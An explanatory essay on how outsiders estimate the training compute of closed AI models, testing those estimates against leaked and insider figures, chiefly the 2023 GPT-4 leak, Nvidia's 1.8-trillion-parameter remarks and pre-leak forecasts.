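# Leaked and Insider Figures as Checks on Outside Estimates of Closed AI Training Runs

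## What do outsiders estimate about a closed training run, and what can check them?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer sets these in a training run, in which many specialised chips process a huge body of text, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total FLOP for a run is its training compute. The "final run" is the one that produces the released model, excluding earlier experiments.

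OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their main models, so outsiders estimate it. Occasionally a figure comes out of a company through a leak, an interview or financial accounts. These figures are often vague, but they are one of the few ways to check how accurate the outside estimates are.

### Two direct routes to training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out two ways to work out training compute from the details of a run. One starts from the model. Each token that passes forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The pass back, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about four more. Hence:

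training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those used on a given token. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's stated total. The formula leaves out the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, but this makes little difference for this run. A fuller count by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% higher.

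The other route starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed that a run turns into useful work. It always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. For Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, about 21 days of training, and a utilization of 49.46%. Multiplying these by the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations instead, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, gives 5.5 × 10^23.

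That agreement is weak evidence because both the 21 days and the 49.46% derive from a single measurement by Meta, 380 tokens per second per chip. For 23 models with enough published detail, the JRC found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. It also cites earlier work that put the gap at a factor of two at most, although the standard deviation suggests that a few pairs differ by more.

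The better route depends on who needs the estimate. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilization. The JRC recommends the hardware route to regulators because it captures whatever training technique a developer used and lets the developer keep the model's design and the dataset's size secret.

The same arithmetic links compute to time and money. Llama 3.1 405B ran for most of its training at about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. At that pace, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), or about 67 days on all 16,384 chips. Multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price gives a cost. At $2 an hour, a round number chosen only for illustration, the cost would be about $53 million. An outsider can also work backwards from a cost to a number of operations, though what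 companies count as "cost" varies a good deal.

When neither direct method works, Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Epoch fits a curve of score against compute for models with documented compute, then uses it to estimate the closed model's compute from its score.

### What open models fill in

Outsiders lack most of the inputs they need to estimate a closed model's training compute. Developers normally keep the parameter count and the number of training tokens secret, so outsiders can't use them to calculate the number of operations. Chips and duration sometimes appear in press reports, but utilization almost never does. The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, can matter as much as utilization, because halving the bits typically doubles the chip's peak speed. Epoch AI infers some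 of the missing inputs. For example, if Google trained a model in a given year, it presumably used its own chips of that generation.

The rest comes from openly documented models. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% as the typical utilization of a large run. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it използвал roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s to train ImageGPT, a 2020 image model. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and 30% utilization, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, about two-thirds higher, which is a tolerable error.

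The error from guessing utilization, the share of the chips' peak computing speed that a run uses, can be larger. The JRC gives a range of 20 to 60%, which is wider than the usual one, and some runs fall at the bottom of it or below. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller European model, records an average of about 21% in pre-training, the main stage of a run, and only 8% in one of the later stages. An outsider's assumption of 40% for pre-training would have been almost twice the recorded figure. Meta reached 38 to 43% on Llama 3.1 405B, and the largest companies have strong reasons to tune their runs, so the usual range is probably a fair guess for them, though it is based on other runs.

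The number of training tokens per parameter is a much less certain assumption. Estimators need it when they have some idea of a model's size but not of its dataset's. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) implies 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 19 for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. Llama 3.1 405B had 39. According to *ÜberWeb* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had 36 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, or 4,500 per parameter. The extreme values come from small models, which developers train far longer than is efficient so that they are both good and cheap to run. The plausible range is narrower for very large models, but outsiders have little evidence for estimating the ratio of a mid-sized model that a company sells to millions of users. Any error in the ratio changes the compute estimate by the same factor.

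Open models are also incompletely documented. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 open releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven met the criterion for training data size, but only two met the criterion for the final training run's compute, and only two met the one for development time. The criteria are strict, and some reports that failed them still gave GPU-hours or a compute budget. Even so, few runs are documented well enough to show what utilization is typical. Developers also sometimes extrapolate utilization from one run to another. *Thomson* (2026) reports a compute figure for a large model that assumes the utilization its developer measured on a smaller one.

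### Why anyone wants the number

Training compute has been the best single predictor of what a new model can do, at least for broad averages over many tasks, and forecasters extrapolate it. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, calculated that if compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024. On a later list by Epoch AI, the earliest model with an estimate that high is Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast was therefore perhaps a few months early, but the list also consists largely of outside estimates. Forecasts of where growth will stop depend on such estimates too. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects this source of growth to end around 2027, when runs reach nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile.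 That result depends on training durations for 38 models, some of them estimated.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and such a model carries extra duties as a possible systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The threshold has critics, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

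Developers may calculate their compute for this purpose by either of the two direct routes, which the European Commission's guidelines (2025) set out in an annex. The figure must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company can do that with its own logs, but outsiders cannot be nearly that accurate. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out.

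### Five kinds of inside figure

The figures that have come from inside the companies differ in who stands behind them and in what they measure.

1. An anonymous leak comes from unnamed people, or from a document that the company did not mean to release. The 2023 accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 are the best-known case.
2. A named executive's remark puts a reputation behind the number but is usually loose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".
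3. A reported cluster size tells how many chips a company has in one place, e.g. the 100,000 H100s that xAI had installed in Memphis by July 2024.
4. Leaked accounts are internal financial records that reach the press. They give a company's spending over a year or so and seldom split it by model.
5. An official filing is a document that the law requires, and a company can face penalties for false statements in it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published such documents when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their spending on research compute from them.

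Hardly any of these figures are given in FLOP. Converting a cost into compute requires a price per GPU-hour, a chip type and a utilization rate. Converting a cluster size requires a duration, a utilization rate and an estimate of the share of the cluster the run used. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,000 of the 24,000 chips in the cluster. Company-wide spending is even harder to convert because it covers far more than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Each conversion relies on the same borrowed assumptions as the outside estimates, so the converted figure is less authoritative than the original inside figure.

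### How close is a match?

The simplest way to measure agreement between an outside estimate and an inside figure is to divide the larger by the smaller. A ratio of 1 is perfect agreement. The two calculations for LLaMA 65B, 5.7 × 10^23 and 5.5 × 10^23, have a ratio of about 1.05.

Whether a ratio of, say, 2 is good depends on how precise the estimate was meant to be. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database, and each grade corresponds to a range that Epoch expects to contain the true value with 90% probability.

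| Grade | True value expected within | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | about 3x either way | The developer reported the details, or left out only utilization |
| Likely | about 10x either way | Something further is unclear, such as the number format |
| Speculative | about 31x either way | Duration and hardware are themselves only plausible ranges |

The top of a "Speculative" estimate's range is almost a thousand times the bottom, so an inside figure that falls within it confirms very little. An inside figure that differs from such an estimate by a factor of 2 is much closer than the estimator promised, while one that differs from a "Confident" estimate by a factor of 5 falls outside the range. The inside figure is also imprecise. "A few $10M's" could mean $20 million or $50 million, which limits the precision of any comparison with it.

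GPT-4 is Epoch AI's own example of a "Speculative" entry, because the estimate takes its training time and hardware from second-hand reporting. Comparing the estimate with that same reporting would give a ratio close to 1, but would check only Epoch AI's arithmetic. A separate Epoch AI list, which uses a different scale, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and in the middle class, "Low-precision".

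## What did the 2023 accounts of GPT-4 say, and do their numbers fit together?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but kept almost everything about its training secret. In its technical report, the company cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset. Thompson (2023) quotes the passage on a running web page about the model. Several of the researchers who helped build GPT-4 spoke to Fortune (2023) but withheld its size and the number of chips used to build it.

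Four months later, figures for all of these were on Twitter.

### Three accounts in four months

The first number appeared on 24 March in Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), an article about Musk's break with the company. It states in one sentence, without a source, that GPT-4 has one trillion parameters. Semafor had interviewed eight people familiar with the story of the break, but nothing connects any of them to the parameter count. OpenAI declined to comment. In a footnote, Thompson joins the sentence about the eight people to the one about the trillion parameters, which makes it seem that eight insiders vouched for the number. The figure was more plausible than the 100 trillion parameters falsely rumoured before the launch.

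The second account came from George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, he described GPT-4 as an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion. Hotz gave no source, and he said he knew less about how OpenAI had trained the model than about its weights. In their show notes, the hosts called the GPT-4 discussion "mostly rumor".

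The Algorithmic Bridge dates Hotz's account to 20 June and adds that Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the AI programming library PyTorch, reaffirmed it later that day. Chintala's words, as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), were weaker than that. He wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people pass such information around without wanting to say it aloud. This is decent evidence that researchers at several companies were repeating the same numbers, but Hotz and Chintala may have heard the story from the same person, so it is weak evidence of a second source.

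The newsletter SemiAnalysis followed with a detailed account on 10 July. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, promised the parameter count, token count, layer count, hardware and costs. They credited "many sources" but named none. Their introduction is free, but the figures are behind a paywall. In January, before GPT-4's launch, Patel had published an article on the limits of dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token). He and Wong say it already outlined GPT-4's architecture. If so, they did not get the basic idea from Hotz.

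Part of Patel and Wong's argument doesn't depend on informants. To produce a token, a chip has to load every parameter in use from memory, so a very large dense model is slow. Patel and Wong calculated that eight Nvidia H100s could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, about the pace of the fastest readers. They put the practical limit for such a server at roughly 300 billion parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100 chips, so if the model has more than a trillion parameters, it must use only some of them at a time. But the evidence for that size comes from the unnamed sources, and a dense model of, say, 150 billion parameters could also have kept up with a reader.

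Yam Peleg, a Twitter user, made the paywalled figures public within a day by posting them in a long thread. Peleg later deleted the thread, and copies went up on the text-sharing site Pastebin. Thompson reproduces the thread at length. Most people who quote "the SemiAnalysis figures" therefore know them from someone else's summary, or from a summary of that summary.

### What the reposts contain

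Peleg's thread gives these figures for the training run:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; two used per token |
| Parameters shared by all tokens | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Hardware and time | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days |
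| Utilization | about 32 to 36% |
| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

According to the thread, OpenAI trained the model on the ordinary text twice and the code four times, so it had far fewer than 13 trillion distinct tokens. The thread also describes how OpenAI split the model across its chips and puts the cost of the run at $63 million.

Peleg's thread mixed his own views with material from SemiAnalysis. Under the words "My own opinion", he guessed that OpenAI had trained on a hand-collected set of college textbooks. The Decoder then listed the textbooks among the key points of the SemiAnalysis report, marking the claim as speculation but not attributing it to Peleg. It also wrote that two web collections, CommonCrawl and RefinedWeb, made up all 13 trillion tokens, although Peleg had put them at five trillion each.

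Readers can spot other errors without inside knowledge. Thompson's one-line summary of the thread changes 16 experts of 111 billion parameters to 15 experts of 120 billion. The total is still about 1.8 trillion, but the design is different, and the new numbers seem to be a mix-up with the model's 120 layers and the 15 stages OpenAI reportedly divided them across. The thread itself says that generating one token takes 560 trillion operations. At two operations per active parameter, 280 billion parameters need 560 billion, a thousand times fewer. The mention of RefinedWeb is also odd, because the makers of the Falcon models presented a dataset of that name in June 2023, about ten months after GPT-4 had finished training. Someone may have used a familiar name for a similar collection, or guessed.

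None of this changes the total for the run, but it shows how easily errors got into the numbers before the public saw them. A wrong digit in the token count would be much harder to spot than a wrong unit.

### Running the numbers both ways

The thread gives enough detail to calculate the training compute by both of the direct routes, from the model and from the machines.

For the model, the starting point is the number of active parameters. Two experts of 111 billion each, plus the 55 billion shared parameters, make 277 billion, which the thread rounds to 280 billion. Hence:

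6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

For the machines, the A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s. With the middle of each range, 34% utilization and 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the result is:

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 8.2 million = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results are the same to three digits, and both are within 2% of the stated 2.15 × 10^25.

Smaller details fit as well. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each, plus the shared 55 billion, come to 1.83 trillion, in line with the headline figure. According to the thread, OpenAI ended up feeding the model 60 million tokens at a time, or 7.5 million per expert. If each token goes to two of the 16 experts, each expert should receive an eighth of the tokens on average, which is 7.5 million.

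The $63 million cost fits less well. At the thread's price of $1 per A100-hour, it would cover 105 days on 25,000 chips, slightly more than the 90 to 100 days given in the thread.

The stated total probably leaves out a later stage of training, because it matches the 13 trillion text tokens alone. According to the thread, after the text-only training OpenAI added a component for reading images and trained on about 2 trillion more tokens. By the same formula, that stage would add at least 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16%. Someone applying the EU's rule on cumulative compute would have to include it.

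### How much the agreement proves

The figures match to three digits mostly because they appear to have been calculated from one another. Dividing the stated 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives a utilization of 35.4% over 90 days or 31.9% over 100 days. The thread's range is 32 to 36%. The utilization was very likely worked out from the other figures, not taken from OpenAI's logs. The total looks calculated too, since 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion is 2.16 × 10^25.

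If that is right, the thread has only four independent inputs: active parameters, tokens, chips and days. Anyone who knew the two formulas could choose any three of them, assume a normal utilization and calculate the fourth. The agreement between the numbers therefore can't show that they came from inside OpenAI.

The thread attributes the low utilization to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart the run from saved copies. This explanation may have come from someone who saw the failures, but any engineer with experience of large clusters would suggest the same thing. The utilization was also not unusually low, since it falls within Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50%, and Meta reached only 38 to 43% two years later with newer chips.

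The test still has some value because invented or carelessly chosen figures could easily have failed it. Suppose GPT-4 had 1.76 trillion parameters, as Hotz's description implies, and used all of them on every token. Training on 13 trillion tokens would then take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what the cluster could do in 95 days at its theoretical peak.

The thread's figure of 13 trillion training tokens would also be a slightly surprising one to invent. In mid-2023 the best-known rule for how much data to use was about 20 tokens per parameter, from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. A forger following it would have given a model with 280 billion active parameters about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 36 trillion counting all 1.8 trillion parameters. Thirteen trillion tokens is about 46 per active parameter, which was unusual for a large model at the time but not far from the 39 that Meta chose for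 Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

The hardware figures are useful even to someone who distrusts all the thread's claims about the model. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. At the JRC's wide utilization range of 20 to 60%, they would perform 1.3 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. So if the number of chips and the duration are about right, the stated total can't be off by much more than a factor of 1.8, whatever the model's design.

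The hardware figures may have been circulating before SemiAnalysis published them. In the June podcast, one of the Latent Space hosts put GPT-4's training at "100 person years". A "person" is Hotz's unit for 20 quadrillion FLOP/s, which the show notes equate to 64 A100s. A hundred person-years is therefore 6,400 A100s working for a year, or 2.3 million chip-days. SemiAnalysis's July figures, 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, give 2.25 to 2.5 million chip-days. The match is closer than one would expect from two unrelated guesses, but the host gave no source and 100 is a very round number. An investment bank's note had also put 25,000 chips into public discussion earlier that year, so the match could come from a shared rumour just as easily as from shared knowledge.

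The same doubt applies to the model's size. Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion parameters is within 4% of the SemiAnalysis total, and The Decoder treated the later report as confirmation. Yet Hotz described eight parts of 220 billion parameters each, while SemiAnalysis described 16 experts of 111 billion each. Hotz may have had a garbled version of the same information. In the SemiAnalysis account, each token uses two experts, which together have 222 billion parameters, close to the size of one of Hotz's parts. Hotz also said that the model does "16 inferences", which matches the number of experts in the later account. If this explanation is correct, the two accounts have a common origin and should count as one.

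Semafor's figure of one trillion parameters is harder to explain. It could be a loose rounding of 1.8 trillion, or it could be wrong. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.8, which would be close for an outside estimate but not for people who are supposed to know the number.

### Nvidia's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

The best later support for the leak comes from Nvidia, which made the chips. According to a transcript that Chiang posted, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in his keynote at the company's conference on 18 March 2024 that the latest "state-of-the-art OpenAI model" has about 1.8 trillion parameters and took several trillion tokens to train. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reports that he named GPT-4, but he does not name it in the transcript, and by then OpenAI also offered a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo.

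Huang then gave a figure for the computation. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes it as "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", which is 3 × 10^25. In the transcript, he says 30, 40 or 50 billion quadrillion, which is 1.4 to 2.3 times the leaked total.

Huang explained the figure as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. That formula is wrong for a mixture of experts, but it gives nearly the right answer here because the total number of parameters, 1.8 trillion, is close to the correct multiplier. The correct multiplier is six times the active parameters, or 1.68 trillion if the leak is accurate. With 13 trillion tokens, Huang's method gives 2.3 × 10^25. He may have had a figure from OpenAI or Microsoft, or his staff may have multiplied two numbers from the leak and rounded up.

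Later in the talk, Huang said that a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters had "apparently" taken three to five months to train, with what the transcript renders as "25,000 amp". He probably meant Ampere, the chip generation of the A100. At 34% utilization, that many A100s would perform 2.1 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three to five months, which includes both the leaked total and the low end of his own range. Huang's company sold the chips, so he may well have known how many OpenAI used, but "apparently" suggests he was repeating what he had heard rather than citing a record.

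Nvidia's engineers used a model of the same size, "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts), as their standard example. Smith and Bonshor (2024), in *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog*, recorded the company's claim that 8,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, could train the model in 90 days. (They mistyped its name as "18.T".) Nvidia's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* says the model has 16 experts, which matches SemiAnalysis's number but not Hotz's. The post does not mention OpenAI.

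Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and OpenAI's first intern, did make the connection. After the keynote, he wrote on social media that "GPT-4-1.8T parameters" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) presented the post as possible confirmation of the leak.

Nvidia may have taken its figures from the detailed specification that had been public since July 2023, so they may not be independent confirmation, even though the company was in a position to know. It wanted a famous, very large mixture-of-experts model to show off its new hardware. Its post on the GB200 system, which promises much faster training and operation for GPT-MoE-1.8T, describes the performance as projected. Engineers can make such projections without the actual model, using only a published description.

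Two details suggest that Nvidia didn't simply copy the leak. Huang's three to five months is a looser range than the leak's 90 to 100 days, and someone working from the leak would more naturally have said "about three months". Nvidia also estimated 90 days of training on Hopper chips, whereas Peleg's thread gave about 55 days for almost the same number of chips, 8,192 H100s. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved on H100s, Nvidia's estimate implies 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% above the leaked total. So Nvidia evidently calculated the training time itself, though possibly for a model whose specification came from the leak.

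On balance, Nvidia's use of the number makes 1.8 trillion total parameters much more believable. A chief executive would be taking a risk if he attributed a badly wrong size to a major customer's model in front of thousands of developers. The support for the training compute is weaker. That total depends on active parameters and tokens, and Huang gave no figure for active parameters and only "several trillion" for tokens. His 3 to 5 × 10^25 supports the order of magnitude but not the specific figure of 2.15 × 10^25.

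OpenAI withheld the numbers when it launched GPT-4 and declined to comment to Semafor. In March 2024, Windows Report wrote that the company had neither confirmed nor denied the SemiAnalysis account. The lack of a denial is little evidence that the account is accurate, because a company that treats its model's design as a trade secret has good reason to leave wrong numbers uncorrected. If it denied the wrong ones, people could take its silence about a right one as confirmation.

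## How close were the estimates of GPT-4 made before the leak?

Outsiders began estimating GPT-4's training compute more than a year before SemiAnalysis published its account in July 2023. Their central estimates ranged from about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The leaked total, 2.15 × 10^25, is near the top of that range, so most of the estimates were too low. These early estimates are a better check on the leak than later ones, because the people who made them can't have copied it.

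### Three totals

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed estimate in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, on the online forum LessWrong. He reviewed it soon after the release in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (2023). He based his calculation on hardware, assuming that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months and that each chip did 160 trillion useful operations a second. His median estimate was 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP, and the leaked total is 3.8 times as large.

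McAleese also gave a spread, with a quarter of the probability above 9.7 × 10^24. Recomputing the spread from his inputs gives about a 5% chance of a run at least as large as the leaked total.

The second estimate comes from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts into one. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) attracted 46 forecasters. Their combined forecast had a median of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with the middle half between 4.9 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^25. Metaculus settled the question at 2.1 × 10^25, which is also Epoch AI's figure, so the official answer is an estimate too. The leaked total is 1.65 times the median.

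That ratio makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The question opened in January 2022 and was scheduled to close at the end of 2023. The final forecast was 1.3 × 10^25, and by then any forecaster could have read the leak.

In a LessWrong post of 6 June 2023, *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, the user johnswentworth cited an earlier Metaculus estimate that put GPT-4 at about 10 to 20 "moles" of FLOP. A mole is 6.02 × 10^23, so the range was 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leaked total is 1.8 to 3.6 times as large, which is a fairer measure of the forecasters' error than 1.65.

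He didn't say which Metaculus question he meant, and there were at least two. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022) asked for the same quantity in different units. With 21 forecasters, its median was 3.95 × 10^24 FLOP, and the leaked figure was 5.4 times higher. The median was still 3.89 × 10^24, with 24 forecasters, when the question closed in January 2025, so evidently almost nobody updated their forecast after the leak. Forecasters on the larger question may not have updated theirs either, in which case its final median mostly reflects opinion from before the leak, but the page doesn't show whether they did.

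The third estimate was the closest. Shortly after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a commenter on LessWrong multiplied 25,000 A100s by a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s, 50% utilization and 90 days:

25,000 × 300 trillion × 0.5 × 7.8 million seconds = 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The commenter rounded this to 3 × 10^25. Before rounding, it is 1.36 times the leaked total.

Epoch AI may have made an even closer estimate before the leak. McAleese's review credits it with a figure of about 2.2 × 10^25, within 3% of the leaked one. The review dates from March 2023, but McAleese edited it at least once, and the Epoch figure looks like a later addition, since he first says he was too low by a factor of about two and in the next paragraph by a factor of four. Epoch AI certainly had a public dashboard before the leak, since *Machine Learning Trends* (2023) went online on 11 April. An undated reader's comment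 under Epoch's announcement of the dashboard mentions a $40 million cost for the GPT-4 run. Epoch AI therefore probably had some estimate of GPT-4 by the spring, but it is uncertain whether the figure was already 2.2 × 10^25.

All these ratios compare estimates with the leaked figure, which could itself be wrong. If the true total were 3 × 10^25, the lowest of the figures Jensen Huang gave in 2024, the LessWrong comment's estimate would be almost exact and McAleese's would be too low by a factor of 5.3.

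### Which inputs caused the error?

McAleese and the LessWrong commenter used the same formula, so their inputs can be compared with those in the leak. For McAleese, the table uses the geometric mean of each range. For example, 5,500 chips is about 2.7 times his minimum, and his maximum is about 2.7 times 5,500.

| | Chips | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
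| McAleese | 5,500 | 160 trillion | 73 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| LessWrong comment | 25,000 | 150 trillion | 90 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Leak | 25,000 | 106 trillion | 95 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Only the speed came from open models. McAleese took his 160 trillion, 51% of the A100's peak, from the paper on Megatron-Turing NLG, a large model that Microsoft and Nvidia had documented. Other published figures were similar. *AI and Compute*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used 163 trillion, which Nvidia researchers had measured on A100s, although CSET warned that this probably overstated the average across all the chips in the cloud. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published before GPT-4's release, cited 46.2% utilization for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, and put the ceiling for A100s at about 60%.

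According to the leak, OpenAI achieved only 32 to 36% utilization. Both calculations used higher rates borrowed from open models, so they overestimated each chip's speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. This was nearly all of the error in the LessWrong comment. In McAleese's estimate, it partly offset other inputs that were too low.

McAleese's estimate was too low mainly because he assumed too few chips. His middle value for the number of chips was too low by a factor of 4.6, compared with 1.3 for the duration. Changing only the number of chips in his calculation, to 25,000, gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.2 times the leaked total. Correcting only the duration would have left his estimate almost three times too low, and correcting only the speed would have made it worse.

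McAleese could not have taken the chip count from an open model, because it depends on the hardware OpenAI had access to. He knew that Microsoft had announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020, yet the middle of his range was little more than half of that. He had also worked out that GPT-3 would have needed about 2,000 of the older V100 chips for a 30-day run, which may be where his lower limit came from. In his review he accepted the view of two forum users, LawrenceC and gwern, that OpenAI had probably used 15,000 chips or more, though LawrenceC had originally called such a number possible "albeit unlikely".

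Better hints were appearing by then. In March, TechSpot's *ChatGPT was made possible thanks to tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs* repeated a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had built OpenAI's supercomputer from tens of thousands of A100s. The figure of 25,000 came from a Morgan Stanley research note, which Boughedda (2023) quoted on 10 February in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity*. The bank's analysts thought "GPT 5" was then training on 25,000 GPUs, about $225 million worth of Nvidia hardware.

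So the note was about a different model, as GPT-4 had finished training the previous August. The LessWrong commenter attributed the note to JP Morgan and applied its number to GPT-4. Gwern used it more carefully, treating the 10,000 chips of 2020 and the 25,000 of early 2023 as the sizes of a growing cluster at two dates, and suggested something like 17,500 in between. With McAleese's other inputs, 17,500 chips would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also within a factor of 1.2 of the leaked figure.

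The analysts didn't explain how they got their number, and the July leak gave the same number for GPT-4. So the estimate that best matches the leak is also the most likely to share a source with it. McAleese's estimate is more independent but matches the leak much less closely.

The commenter was also lucky in assuming a three-month run. Official information established only that the run ended in August 2022, and suggested that it started after GPT-3.5 was finished. Another user objected that this left five months or more, not three. In the comments under Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4*, gwern estimated about six months, and McAleese's review gave four to seven. With six months, the commenter's calculation would have given 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.7 times the leaked total. If the leak is right, McAleese's original range of one to six months was correct, and his revision made it less accurate.

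### An estimate without any chips

Outsiders could estimate GPT-4's training run fairly closely without a hint about hardware, at least once OpenAI had published the model's test scores. McAleese, who had most of the information needed, fitted a straight line relating earlier models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On that line, GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% corresponded to a loss of about 1.85.

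DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gives a formula connecting loss with a model's size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

At the same paper's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is half the leaked total and uses only published models and OpenAI's published score.

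McAleese did not do this calculation, and its accuracy is partly luck. Loss falls so slowly as compute rises that a small error in the loss produces a large error in the compute estimate. A loss of 1.84 would have given about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and 1.87 about 5 × 10^24. A straight line through a handful of test scores isn't reliable to the second decimal place. McAleese's own forecast shows the difficulty. He predicted a score of 79.4%, which a commenter pointed out meant about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

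### Guesses about the model

The same people mostly guessed that GPT-4 had between 200 and 500 billion parameters, all active on every token. The leak described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 3.6 to 9 times as many.

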